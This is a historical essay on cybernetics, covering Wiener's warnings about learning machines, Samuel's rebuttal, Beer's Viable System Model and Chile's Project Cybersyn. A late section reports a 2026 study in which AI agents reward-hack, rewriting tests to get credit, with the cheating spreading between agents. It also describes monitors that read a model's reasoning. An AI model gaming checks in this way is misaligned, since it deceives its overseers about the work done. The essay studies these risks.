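Wiener's warnings about automatic machines first concerned weapons, then jobs, and only later machines that learn. In *A Scientist Rebels*, printed in the *Atlantic Monthly* in January 1947, Wiener (1947) refused to send a paper from his war research to a scientist who had asked for it while working on guided missiles at an aircraft company. He thought such missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and he did not expect to publish any more work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He conceded that the protest was a formality, because the government owned the paper and the company could get it with enough effort. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, published in the socialist paper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but of limited use, and thought Wiener's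 opponents had lower morals but better logic.

Two years later Wiener took a more practical step and wrote to Walter Reuther, head of the American car workers' union. A large corporation had asked Wiener whether it should start making servomechanisms. He would have recommended a small, cheap computer that takes readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers, drives the machinery and checks the results through further instruments. He expected it to lead to car assembly lines without workers. *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949) explains why he turned the company down. By now he accepted that refusing was not enough, since other people would soon offer industry the same idea. He proposed that the union either help to make the machines and keep the profits for labour, or try to suppress the idea, and he offered to back either policy without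 payment. The Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) catalogues their correspondence, which runs to 1952.

### Work and human dignity

Wiener (1950) took the argument to the public in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor" and argued that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its conditions. He predicted that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He expected the new tools to take ten to twenty years to become established, or less than five if a major war came, and to replace clerks as well as factory workers.

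Wiener objected to any organisation that uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", whether or not it owns a computer. He thought repetitive work deadly dull and did not want to save it. He argued that an ant's body limits it to a fixed routine, while a human being can spend half a lifetime learning, so a job that needs only a routine wastes most of a person's abilities. Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, finds an ethics close to Aristotle's in these passages. In this ethics, people live well by learning and adapting, and justice therefore requires freedom to develop, equal treatment, goodwill, and no more compulsion than a community needs. Bynum admits that many of the passages are "disappointingly sketchy".

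Wiener revised the book in 1954 and wrote that he felt less pessimistic because he had met business managers who took the danger seriously. No depression on the scale he feared occurred. Samuel (1981) pointed out in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined still did not fully exist, and that computers had instead succeeded mainly at storing and processing information, which Wiener had thought they could not do.

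### The argument of 1960

Wiener's best example was the checkers program written by Samuel, an IBM researcher. According to *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* in American Scientist, Samuel began work on the program in the early 1950s, and it learned from its wins and losses against various opponents, including itself.

A simple program of this type gives each legal move a score. In his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener imagined weights of 9 for command of the board, 4 for mobility and 4 for the number of pieces. Suppose one move gains a unit of command, and another gains a unit of mobility and two pieces. The first scores 9 and the second 12, so the program chooses the second. With weights of 10, 3 and 2, the scores become 10 and 7, and it chooses the first. If the weights never change, a trick that beats the program once will always beat it. Wiener used "learning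 machine" for a machine that changes its own policy in the light of its past results. A learning version of this program stops from time to time, reviews its old games and looks for the weights that would have fitted the wins better than the losses.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play such a program was markedly better than the person who had written it, although it was still clumsy in the endgame. The paper, which he adapted from a lecture to scientists in Chicago, contains an argument that runs roughly as follows:

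1. A learning machine can find strategies that its designer did not foresee.
2. It can act faster than people can work out what it is doing.
3. People can stop it in time only if they find out in time that something is wrong.
4. It pursues the aim in its program, whatever its owner had in mind.
5. So if the two aims differ, it may do great harm before anyone intervenes.

Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine eventually. But they may not understand it until long after it has finished its task, just as a car may hit a wall before its driver has time to react.

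The step about stopping the machine is the most cybernetic part of the paper. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who falls over because they get no feedback about the position of their limbs. An operator who has an off switch but doesn't know when to use it has the same problem. Stopping a machine is a feedback loop, and a feedback loop fails when its signal is late or missing, however strong the correction is.

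Wiener gave two practical examples of machines pursuing a stated aim literally. In the first, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production and is bankrupted by unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In the second, a machine decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game left out something the country cared about, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival. Wiener also cited W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident.

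Wiener concluded that people who use such a machine need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want and not a "colorful imitation" of it, if they cannot effectively interfere with the machine once they have started it. By contrast, a factory owner who counts the stock every Friday can correct the program after losing a week's bottles.

Wiener also compared the machine to a slave. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener argued that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and that many clever Greek slaves must have controlled their Roman masters. The comparison is weaker than the rest of the paper, because a slave has interests of his own and a checkers program has none outside the game. It works better as a point about delegation. An owner who wants a servant to find methods he could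 not have thought of himself cannot approve each one in advance, so he gives up some control even if the servant has no wish to rebel.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* that September. In the passages that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, apart from rare malfunctions, puts out only what people have put in. He held that any apparent intention in the machine is either the programmer's own or a subsidiary one derived from it by the programmer's rules. Samuel argued that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that people are as mechanical as machines.

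The second alternative would not have troubled Wiener, who had held for years that humans, as objects of scientific study, were no different from machines. But his warning holds even if Samuel is right. If the owner of the bottle factory instructs the program to maximise production, it works out that it should run the furnaces all night and order more sand. These subsidiary intentions follow from the owner's instruction by the programmer's rules, and the machine has no will. The owner still goes bankrupt, because the aim put into the machine was badly stated.

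Wiener had begun his paper with the saying that nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in. He complained that people took it to mean that humans would always be able to correct a machine. Samuel defended the saying, but it does not support that conclusion, since a person can write every rule in a program and still learn too late what the rules lead to. Samuel's reply is more effective against Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves and his remark that the machine dominance foreseen by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler was coming "nearer and nearer", because both suggest a machine with wishes of its own.

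In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener returned to the objection that the designer builds in all of the machine's intelligence. He agreed that this was true in one sense, but argued that if Samuel had foreseen everything his checkers program would learn, he should have beaten it easily. Instead, it beat him rather consistently for a considerable period. Wiener added that Samuel, who was no expert, won again after a little more study and practice. The episode is good evidence that a program can do what its author did not foresee, but it does not show that Samuel lost control of the program, since he could have stopped the game whenever he liked.

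Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and expected it to reduce unemployment. In 1981 he wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that the fears had proved "largely unjustified". That was a reasonable verdict on the forecast of mass unemployment, but it was premature on the 1960 argument about fast machines that choose their own actions, because by Samuel's own account computers had so far been used mostly to handle information. Samuel also recalled that Wiener had been much calmer in 1952, partly because he thought computers too bulky ever to rival the brain. He then described the chips that were about to put a million circuit elements on a square centimetre, which removed that reason for calm.

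### Keeping a person in the loop

*God and Golem, Inc.* gives more advice than the 1960 paper on what to do. Wiener argued that people usually get what they want by feedback, and can turn back when an intermediate stage looks wrong. The danger grows when designers put the whole feedback loop inside a machine that no one can inspect until it has finished. He said he would hate to ride in the first car to steer itself by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over.

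Wiener considered fail-safe devices, then a popular answer to the risk of accidental nuclear war, necessary but "most emphatically" not sufficient. An engineer can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it breaks down, because the engineer already knows that pumps can explode. The method is of little use against a danger that nobody has recognised.

Wiener thought some of the trouble lay in the people who buy the machines. He called them gadget worshippers and suspected that many wanted to escape responsibility for a terrible decision by leaving it to a device that seemed objective. He expected the official who launched the final atomic war to ease his conscience this way.

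Wiener proposed dividing the work between people and machines. Machines can learn only if there is a test of success. Checkers has a perfect one, but nobody could write down the rules of a good translation. One machine could translate English into Danish and a second could translate it back, but a person would still have to judge whether the original was recognisable. Wiener therefore wanted an expert translator to criticise the machine's work and teach it through exercises, as a schoolteacher would. He wanted doctors to keep the same role in diagnosis. Developers now do something similar when they train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers.

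### Influence and rediscovery

The clearest case of direct influence is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who took Wiener's phrase as the title of an essay, *The Purpose Put into the Machine* (2019), and quoted the warning in his book *Human Compatible* the same year. Wiener advised people to be quite sure of the purpose before they start the machine, but Russell thinks they never can be, so he proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and try to learn it from how they behave. Such a machine has a reason to ask before it acts and to let someone switch it off, since the person may have information it lacks. If the design works, it also solves the problem of the clever slave, because the machine defers to people as a result of its own reasoning.

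Other writers seem to have reached the same ideas without Wiener. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, wrote about the dangers of literally granted wishes in his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Readers who knew that literature before they found the 1960 paper were struck by how much the two overlapped, which suggests that the paper was not a familiar source. Shared images are weak evidence of influence, because the fables were widely known. Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* feature *Will the computer outwit man?*, opened with Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom Wiener had also used. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* correctly places Wiener decades ahead of Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, but does not show that either learned from him.

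There is a good case that the parallel with today's concerns is overdrawn. For most of his career, Wiener was more afraid of people than of machines. In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he discussed a French friar's idea of a machine that governs the state. He thought the machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, but he feared that a few people would use such machines to control the rest. A month before his death in March 1964, an interviewer asked him whether talk of thinking robots taking over the earth was science fiction. He replied in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that it was, unless people decided to leave everything to the machine, a danger he called "intellectual laziness".

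Modern neural networks also differ from the machines in Wiener's examples, where someone writes down the aim and gets it wrong. Developers cannot write an aim into a neural network directly. They reward some outputs over others, and the network may learn something different from what they intended even if the rewards were well chosen. Checking the purpose beforehand, as Wiener advised, does not solve that problem. Safety writers are therefore well supported when they cite his conditional warning about fast machines and badly stated aims, but they have less support for claiming that he predicted machines with plans of their own.

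### Wiener's claims and the AI systems of 2026

Today's AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, allow a more direct test of the claim about literal-minded machines. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating to get credit for a task without achieving its purpose. Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

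In a case like this, the machine earns credit for something its owner does not want, as Wiener feared. Whether the monkey's paw is a good comparison depends on why the agent cheats. A literal-minded agent rewrites the tests because its instructions don't rule that out, and a better instruction would stop it. An agent that had learned the habit from earlier rewards might rewrite them even when told not to. Wiener's 1954 text describes this second agent better. In it he distinguished machines that cannot learn, which are completely literal-minded, from those that can, which he compared to the djinnee in the bottle. A learning machine, he wrote, is "in no way" obliged to make decisions that people would have made or would accept. By 1964 he had dropped this distinction and was calling learning machines literal-minded as well.

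Wiener's other main claim, that stopping a machine takes information as well as a switch, matches what at least one leading developer, OpenAI, now does. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes programs that read a model's written reasoning before it acts, monitor its internal state and send anything suspicious to an automated investigator. The company estimates that this takes about 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run. It partly addresses the mismatch of speeds that worried Wiener, because the monitors work as fast as the models they watch. But since the monitors are also machines, someone still has to specify correctly what they should look for.

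People can still stop the slower parts of the process. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI suspended some training for two weeks while it tightened its safeguards, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. Wiener's condition doesn't cover a training run that lasts for weeks, because people have time to think, but it still applies to a model already in use, which can take many actions before anyone has read a report of the first.

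## Stafford Beer, Chile and the end of a single movement, 1959 onwards

Wiener had thought his statistical methods were unsuited to economic policy. Stafford Beer (1926–2002) started instead from variety, Ashby's measure of how many states a system can take. Beer had been a production controller in a steelworks, and he published his first book on cybernetics, *Cybernetics and Management*, in 1959. The historian Eden Medina recounts in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2012) that Beer redefined the field as the "science of effective organization".

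### From variety to management

A factory with 20 machines, each of which can be running, idle or broken, has 3²⁰ possible states, about 3.5 billion, and no manager can prepare a response to each one. By Ashby's law of requisite variety, a manager with too few responses cannot control the results. Beer (1989), in *The Viable System Model*, drew two remedies from the law. A firm can reduce the variety that reaches the manager, for example by reporting only machines that have stood still for more than an hour. It can also amplify the variety of the manager's responses. If the manager tells the foremen to restart any stopped machine within a shift, by whatever means they choose, one instruction leads to a different action at each machine.

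Beer's example of an instruction that amplifies nothing was an order to cut all stocks or costs by 10%, which gives nobody a way to tell one stock from another. He also pointed out that psychiatrists had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so finer diagnosis did little to help them manage an illness.

Beer thought Ashby's law was as important to management as Newton's laws are to physics. Ashby accepted that the law limits the channels that carry information, but he doubted that anyone could use it to compare whole blocks of variety, such as a market and the firm that serves it. His doubt was justified, because the theorem concerns a table of disturbances, responses and outcomes, and nobody has such a table for a market. The law also doesn't help managers choose which details to leave out. For example, a manager who hears only about stopped machines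 will miss one that runs all day and turns out bad parts.

### The Viable System Model

Beer's Viable System Model is his account of the five functions an organisation needs to survive in a changing environment. He developed it over 30 years, basing it partly on the human nervous system. The table applies the model to an imaginary cement plant and to the industry that contains the plant.

| Function | In the cement plant | In the cement industry |
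|---|---|---|
| System One: do the work | Quarry, kiln and packing shed | The individual plants |
| System Two: prevent conflict between the working units | A timetable that matches the quarry's output to the kiln's needs | A delivery schedule that stops plants competing for the same trucks |
| System Three: manage the present | A production manager, who divides labour and fuel among the units | A committee that divides fuel and spare parts among the plants |
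| System Four: study the outside world and the future | An engineer who studies new kilns and local demand | Planners who forecast how much the country will build |
| System Five: set policy and identity | The plant's council | The industry's governing board |

The plant, with its own five systems, is one of the System One units of the industry, and the industry is one unit of the national economy. Beer called this recursion. Recursion reduces variety at every level, because the industry's board can treat the plant as a single unit and ignore the kiln unless the plant has trouble that its own systems cannot handle.

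System Two prevents the hunting that Wiener had described in steering engines. Without a timetable, the quarry may send too much stone, cut back when the kiln staff complain, and then send too little. Managers in System Three look after today's output and those in System Four look after tomorrow's, so they have to argue with each other, and System Five settles the balance. Beer warned that directors usually win promotion from System Three. If System Four is weak, they return to the daily problems they know best. The firm then reacts to every disturbance but plans nothing, and Beer compared it to a cat without the upper part of its brain.

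Beer claimed that the five functions are necessary and sufficient for survival, and he denied that the model was merely an analogy with the body. His evidence was that he and others had fitted it to bakeries, steelmakers, insurers and governments. That shows the model is flexible, but testing the claim would mean checking whether organisations that lack one of the functions fail. Beer made that test hard to apply, because he held that an organisation that still exists may already be on its way to collapse.

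Applying the model to an organisation also required judgment. Raúl Espejo, a leading member of the Chilean team, recalls in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022) that the team could not tell from Beer's book whether a factory's quality control belonged to System One, Three or Four. He later sold software based on the team's work to European companies, and found that they valued his help in modelling their organisations more than the software. The model therefore has a good record as a checklist for consultants but a much weaker one as a scientific law.

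### Building Project Cybersyn

Salvador Allende became president of Chile in November 1970, with a plan to reach socialism by constitutional means. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries, according to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*. The state development corporation had to manage many of these businesses. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer who held the corporation's third-highest post, wrote to Beer and asked how to apply cybernetics to the task. Beer replied that he would give up any of his other contracts for the chance, and he arrived in Santiago on 4 November.

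Eight days later Beer explained the Viable System Model to Allende, who had trained as a pathologist and followed the biology easily. Beer had meant System Five to stand for the president, but when he reached it, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, the people." The story comes from Beer's memory, though his interpreter confirmed it to Medina in 2003.

The national computer centre could spare the team only one mainframe, but the state telecommunications company had 400 unused telex machines in storage, which could send typed messages over existing lines. Beer proposed that the nationalised factories telex their figures to Santiago every day for the mainframe to process. Some remote factories had to send theirs by horse to the nearest telex station, according to *Cybersyn*, by Metaphorum, a group that promotes Beer's work.

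Engineers drew a flow chart of each factory and agreed with its managers and workers which quantities to watch. Beer's method turned these into ratios. Suppose a cement plant makes 60 tonnes an hour, could make 80 with its present equipment and labour, and could make 100 without its known bottlenecks. Its productivity is 60/80, or 0.75. Its "latency", the share of its potential output that it could already achieve, is 80/100, or 0.8. Its overall performance is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. A ratio has no units, so officials could compare a cement plant with a textile mill.

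The statistical software, Cyberstride, looked for unusual changes in these figures. The main difficulty was telling one bad day from the start of a decline. For this it used Bayesian forecasting, which revises the odds of each explanation as new data arrive. Suppose a plant that normally makes 100 tonnes a day reports 80, and the program calculates that a one-day fluke is three times as likely as a lasting drop. If the plant reports 80 again the next day, and that figure is ten times as likely after a lasting drop as after a fluke, the odds become 10 to 3 in favor of a lasting drop. The London office of the consulting firm Arthur Andersen wrote a temporary version of Cyberstride while Chilean engineers worked on a permanent one.

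Under Beer's plan, the warning would go first to the factory, which had an agreed time to solve the problem. If the factory failed, the software would alert the next level up. Beer called such an alert "algedonic", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure.

In March 1972 the project took the name Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy". It had two other parts. CHECO, a simulator of the Chilean economy, was meant to let officials test long-term policies before adopting them. The operations room was a hexagon with white fibreglass chairs, where officials pressed buttons in the armrests to change the displays. The displays looked electronic, but they were slides drawn by hand by designers and projected from behind the screens.

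| Part | How far it got |
|---|---|
| Telex network | In use across the country by October 1972 |
| Cyberstride | First results in March 1972 and a working prototype by January 1973; the permanent version needed a study of every firm |
| CHECO | Early versions only, with no working prototype by January 1973 |
| Operations room | A prototype that Allende visited on 30 December 1972, but that never went into regular use |

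Even the parts that worked were slower than Beer intended. Espejo writes that data and reports arrived a few days late, which the team called "almost real time". Some firms sent their figures so late that they received warnings about events that had already happened, which gave them little reason to keep sending data.

### The strike and the coup

In October 1972 some 40,000 truck owners went on strike against the government. They had substantial financial support from the United States, and some of them blocked roads by force. Flores set up a command centre in the presidential palace and connected it by telex to separate centres for transport, energy, food and other needs. Officials used the network to find out which roads were open and where trucks and fuel were available. Beer estimated that it carried 2,000 messages a day. The strike ended on 2 November, and people who had used the network,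 including some from outside Beer's team, agreed that it had helped the government survive.

Metaphorum tells a more dramatic story, in which the government delivered everything important within 24 hours and the strikers gave up. It also dates the strike to 1973. Medina's account, which draws on archives and interviews, is more reliable. Metaphorum also repeats Beer's estimate that the government managed with 10% to 30% of the country's normal transport, but Beer was not a neutral judge.

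The strike is good evidence that fast messages help a government use scarce trucks well. It did not test Cyberstride, the simulator or the operations room, because the government didn't need them for this job. It also did not test the Viable System Model, since much of the benefit may have come from Flores's decision to bring ministers, party leaders and union representatives together in one place. When truck owners struck again in August 1973, the network again helped officials find vehicles and open roads, but it could not stop attacks on the trucks, buses and trains that were still running. By mid-August, 20 people had died.

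The first strike led Flores and Beer to opposite conclusions. Flores still thought Cybersyn useful, but he saw that it could not cure inflation, restore foreign credit or prevent a coup. Beer wanted to extend Cybersyn from production to distribution and consumption.

On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew the government, and Allende died. The military stopped the project, and one officer or soldier attacked the slides in the operations room with a knife. The new regime later sold most of the nationalised firms, so it had no use for a system to manage them. Cybersyn had lasted less than two years, mostly during an economic crisis, and it never regulated the economy as Beer had planned. Its end is therefore weak evidence about whether the complete system would have worked.

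### Decentralisation or central control

Allende had told Beer that the system must be "decentralizing, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic", but the press described the opposite. In January 1973 the British *Observer* ran the headline "Chile Run by Computer" and described a secret system that controlled the entire economy. The Chilean magazine *Qué Pasa* told readers that the governing coalition was controlling them by computer. These reports were badly exaggerated, since the project had only one mainframe and most of its parts were unfinished.

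Beer could reasonably argue that the design decentralised power, because each factory heard about a problem first and had time to solve it before anyone above could step in. But as Metaphorum acknowledges, a unit was autonomous only while it stayed within limits set by the needs of the whole. The government owned the computer and the network, and the equipment could not have stopped it from tightening those limits or reading the figures sooner. During the strike, officials used the same telex machines to direct the country's transport from central command posts, a sensible response to an emergency that also shows how easily the network could serve central control.

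Andrew Pickering made a related criticism of the Viable System Model, which he called "an invention of technical experts which accorded technical experts key positions". Umbau's *Hidden Histories of Technology and Cybernetics in Latin America* (2026) replies that the model was designed for local autonomy and democratic participation. This accurately describes Beer's intentions, but it does not settle who held power in practice. Beer recommended only after the October strike that workers, rather than outside engineers, should model their own factories.

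In *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), her history of the project, Medina also argues that the system's designers pictured the worker as a man in a factory. She says they left out women, peasants and even miners, although mining was central to Chile's economy. Consistent with her criticism, Beer said the best person to describe a plant was "the man whose life is spent working in it". Even if it had decentralised industry as Beer hoped, a system built around this worker could have given more power to some Chileans while ignoring many others.

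Metaphorum objects to Medina's earlier article, *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006), and includes her among commentators who see Cybersyn as a technocratic dream. That is a poor summary of her view, because the article examines how the system's structure reflected the government's socialist ideas, and she later called the *Observer* report damaging and untrue.

### Later projects in Latin America

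Recent research has found that Beer's work in the region extended beyond Chile. His consulting firm had worked for Chile's largest steel producer in the 1960s, as José-Carlos Mariátegui describes in *Beyond Project Cybersyn* (2025). In Peru, a research centre planned a system similar to Cybersyn with help from Carlos Senna de Figueiredo, a Brazilian mathematician who had worked on the Chilean project and fled Santiago on the day of the coup.

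The clearest technical success was URUCIB, an information system that Uruguayan engineers led by Victor Ganón built for their president between 1986 and 1988. Beer advised them, although he doubted that anyone could write such advanced software in Uruguay. The system warned early of unusual changes in economic data, and Uruguay exported it to Argentina and Nicaragua. After a change of government in 1990, officials gradually dismantled it. Espejo considers it an impressive information system but found little sign that the Viable System Model had changed how the country was governed. URUCIB is therefore better evidence for Cyberstride's statistical method than for Beer's theory of organisation.

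The theory had more influence in Colombia, where Angela Espinosa led projects in auditing and educational reform from the 1990s. Beer had less success in Mexico, where he spent more than a year trying to improve food distribution while officials who did no work pocketed the funds. His project in Venezuela collapsed during the economic crisis and riots of 1989. Mariátegui blames corruption and political instability for these failures. That is plausible, but a theory of how organisations survive ought to offer some help with those conditions.

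### The Soviet network

The Soviet Union had far more engineers and a much more stable government than Chile, but it never built its planned national network. In the early 1950s Soviet newspapers attacked cybernetics as a capitalist fraud, and a 1954 philosophical dictionary called it a reactionary pseudoscience. Opinion changed after Stalin's death. A leading philosophy journal published a defence of the field in 1955, and the Academy of Sciences set up a council on cybernetics in 1959. In the 1960s the mathematician Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed OGAS, a network to manage the whole planned economy. It would have connected a centre in Moscow to regional computer centres and thousands of local ones. In 1970 the Politburo, the country's highest political body, declined to fund the full plan after opposition from the finance minister, and approved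 a much smaller programme of separate computer systems. The historian Slava Gerovitch, in *InterNyet* (2008), explains the failure largely by rivalry between the ministries OGAS was supposed to coordinate, which wanted to keep control of their own information. Chile's network, by contrast, had the president's support until a coup ended it.

### Separate directions

By the 1970s, people still using cybernetic ideas no longer shared a programme of research. Gregory Bateson had taken the ideas into psychiatry. In 1956 he and three colleagues proposed that schizophrenia could result from a "double bind", in which a child repeatedly receives contradictory messages and can neither obey them all nor point out the contradiction. For example, a mother may ask for affection and stiffen when she gets it. Later research did not establish this as a cause of schizophrenia, but the idea helped to shape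 family therapy, which looks for the source of a problem in a pattern of relationships and not just in one patient. Margaret Mead, the anthropologist who had attended the Macy Conferences with Bateson, asked the American Society for Cybernetics to apply cybernetic ideas to its own running in an address published in 1968.

Heinz von Foerster, the physicist who had edited the conference transactions, developed this idea into second-order cybernetics, which includes the observer in the system being studied. If an inspector's visits lead a factory to report better figures, a first-order account treats the figures as a measurement of the factory, while a second-order account also has to explain the inspector's effect on them. Von Foerster ran a laboratory at the University of Illinois that relied heavily on military funding. It closed in the mid-1970s, after Congress limited such funding to work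 with a direct military purpose.

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who were close to von Foerster's circle, introduced the related idea of autopoiesis, or self-production. A living cell, for example, makes the molecules and the membrane that keep it a cell. Beer borrowed the term for the System One units that produce an organisation. He used it more loosely, since a cement plant makes cement but not normally its own kilns and workers.

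The English cybernetician Gordon Pask developed conversation theory in the 1970s. It treats learning as an exchange in which teacher and student have to reach an agreed understanding. He tested for this understanding through "teachback", in which the student explains the subject back to the teacher. Pask also distinguished students who learn one step at a time from those who look for the overall pattern first. In his experiments, students did much better when the material suited their approach.

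Stewart Brand brought cybernetics to the American counterculture. His *Whole Earth Catalog*, first published in 1968, offered ideas about whole systems alongside tools for people who wanted to live independently, many of them in communes. He later published a long conversation with Bateson and Mead about the movement's early days, and in 1985 he co-founded the WELL, an early online community.

The political scientist Thomas Rid argues in *Rise of the Machines* (2016) that cybernetics became a popular myth about the future of machines, sometimes hopeful and sometimes frightening. When a prediction failed, believers could move it further into the future and keep the myth. Rid follows the myth from Wiener's wartime work through Brand's circle to cyberspace and cyberwar. His account explains well how the prefix "cyber" outlived the movement, but it fits Beer and Pask less well, because they built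 systems that people could try out and find inadequate.
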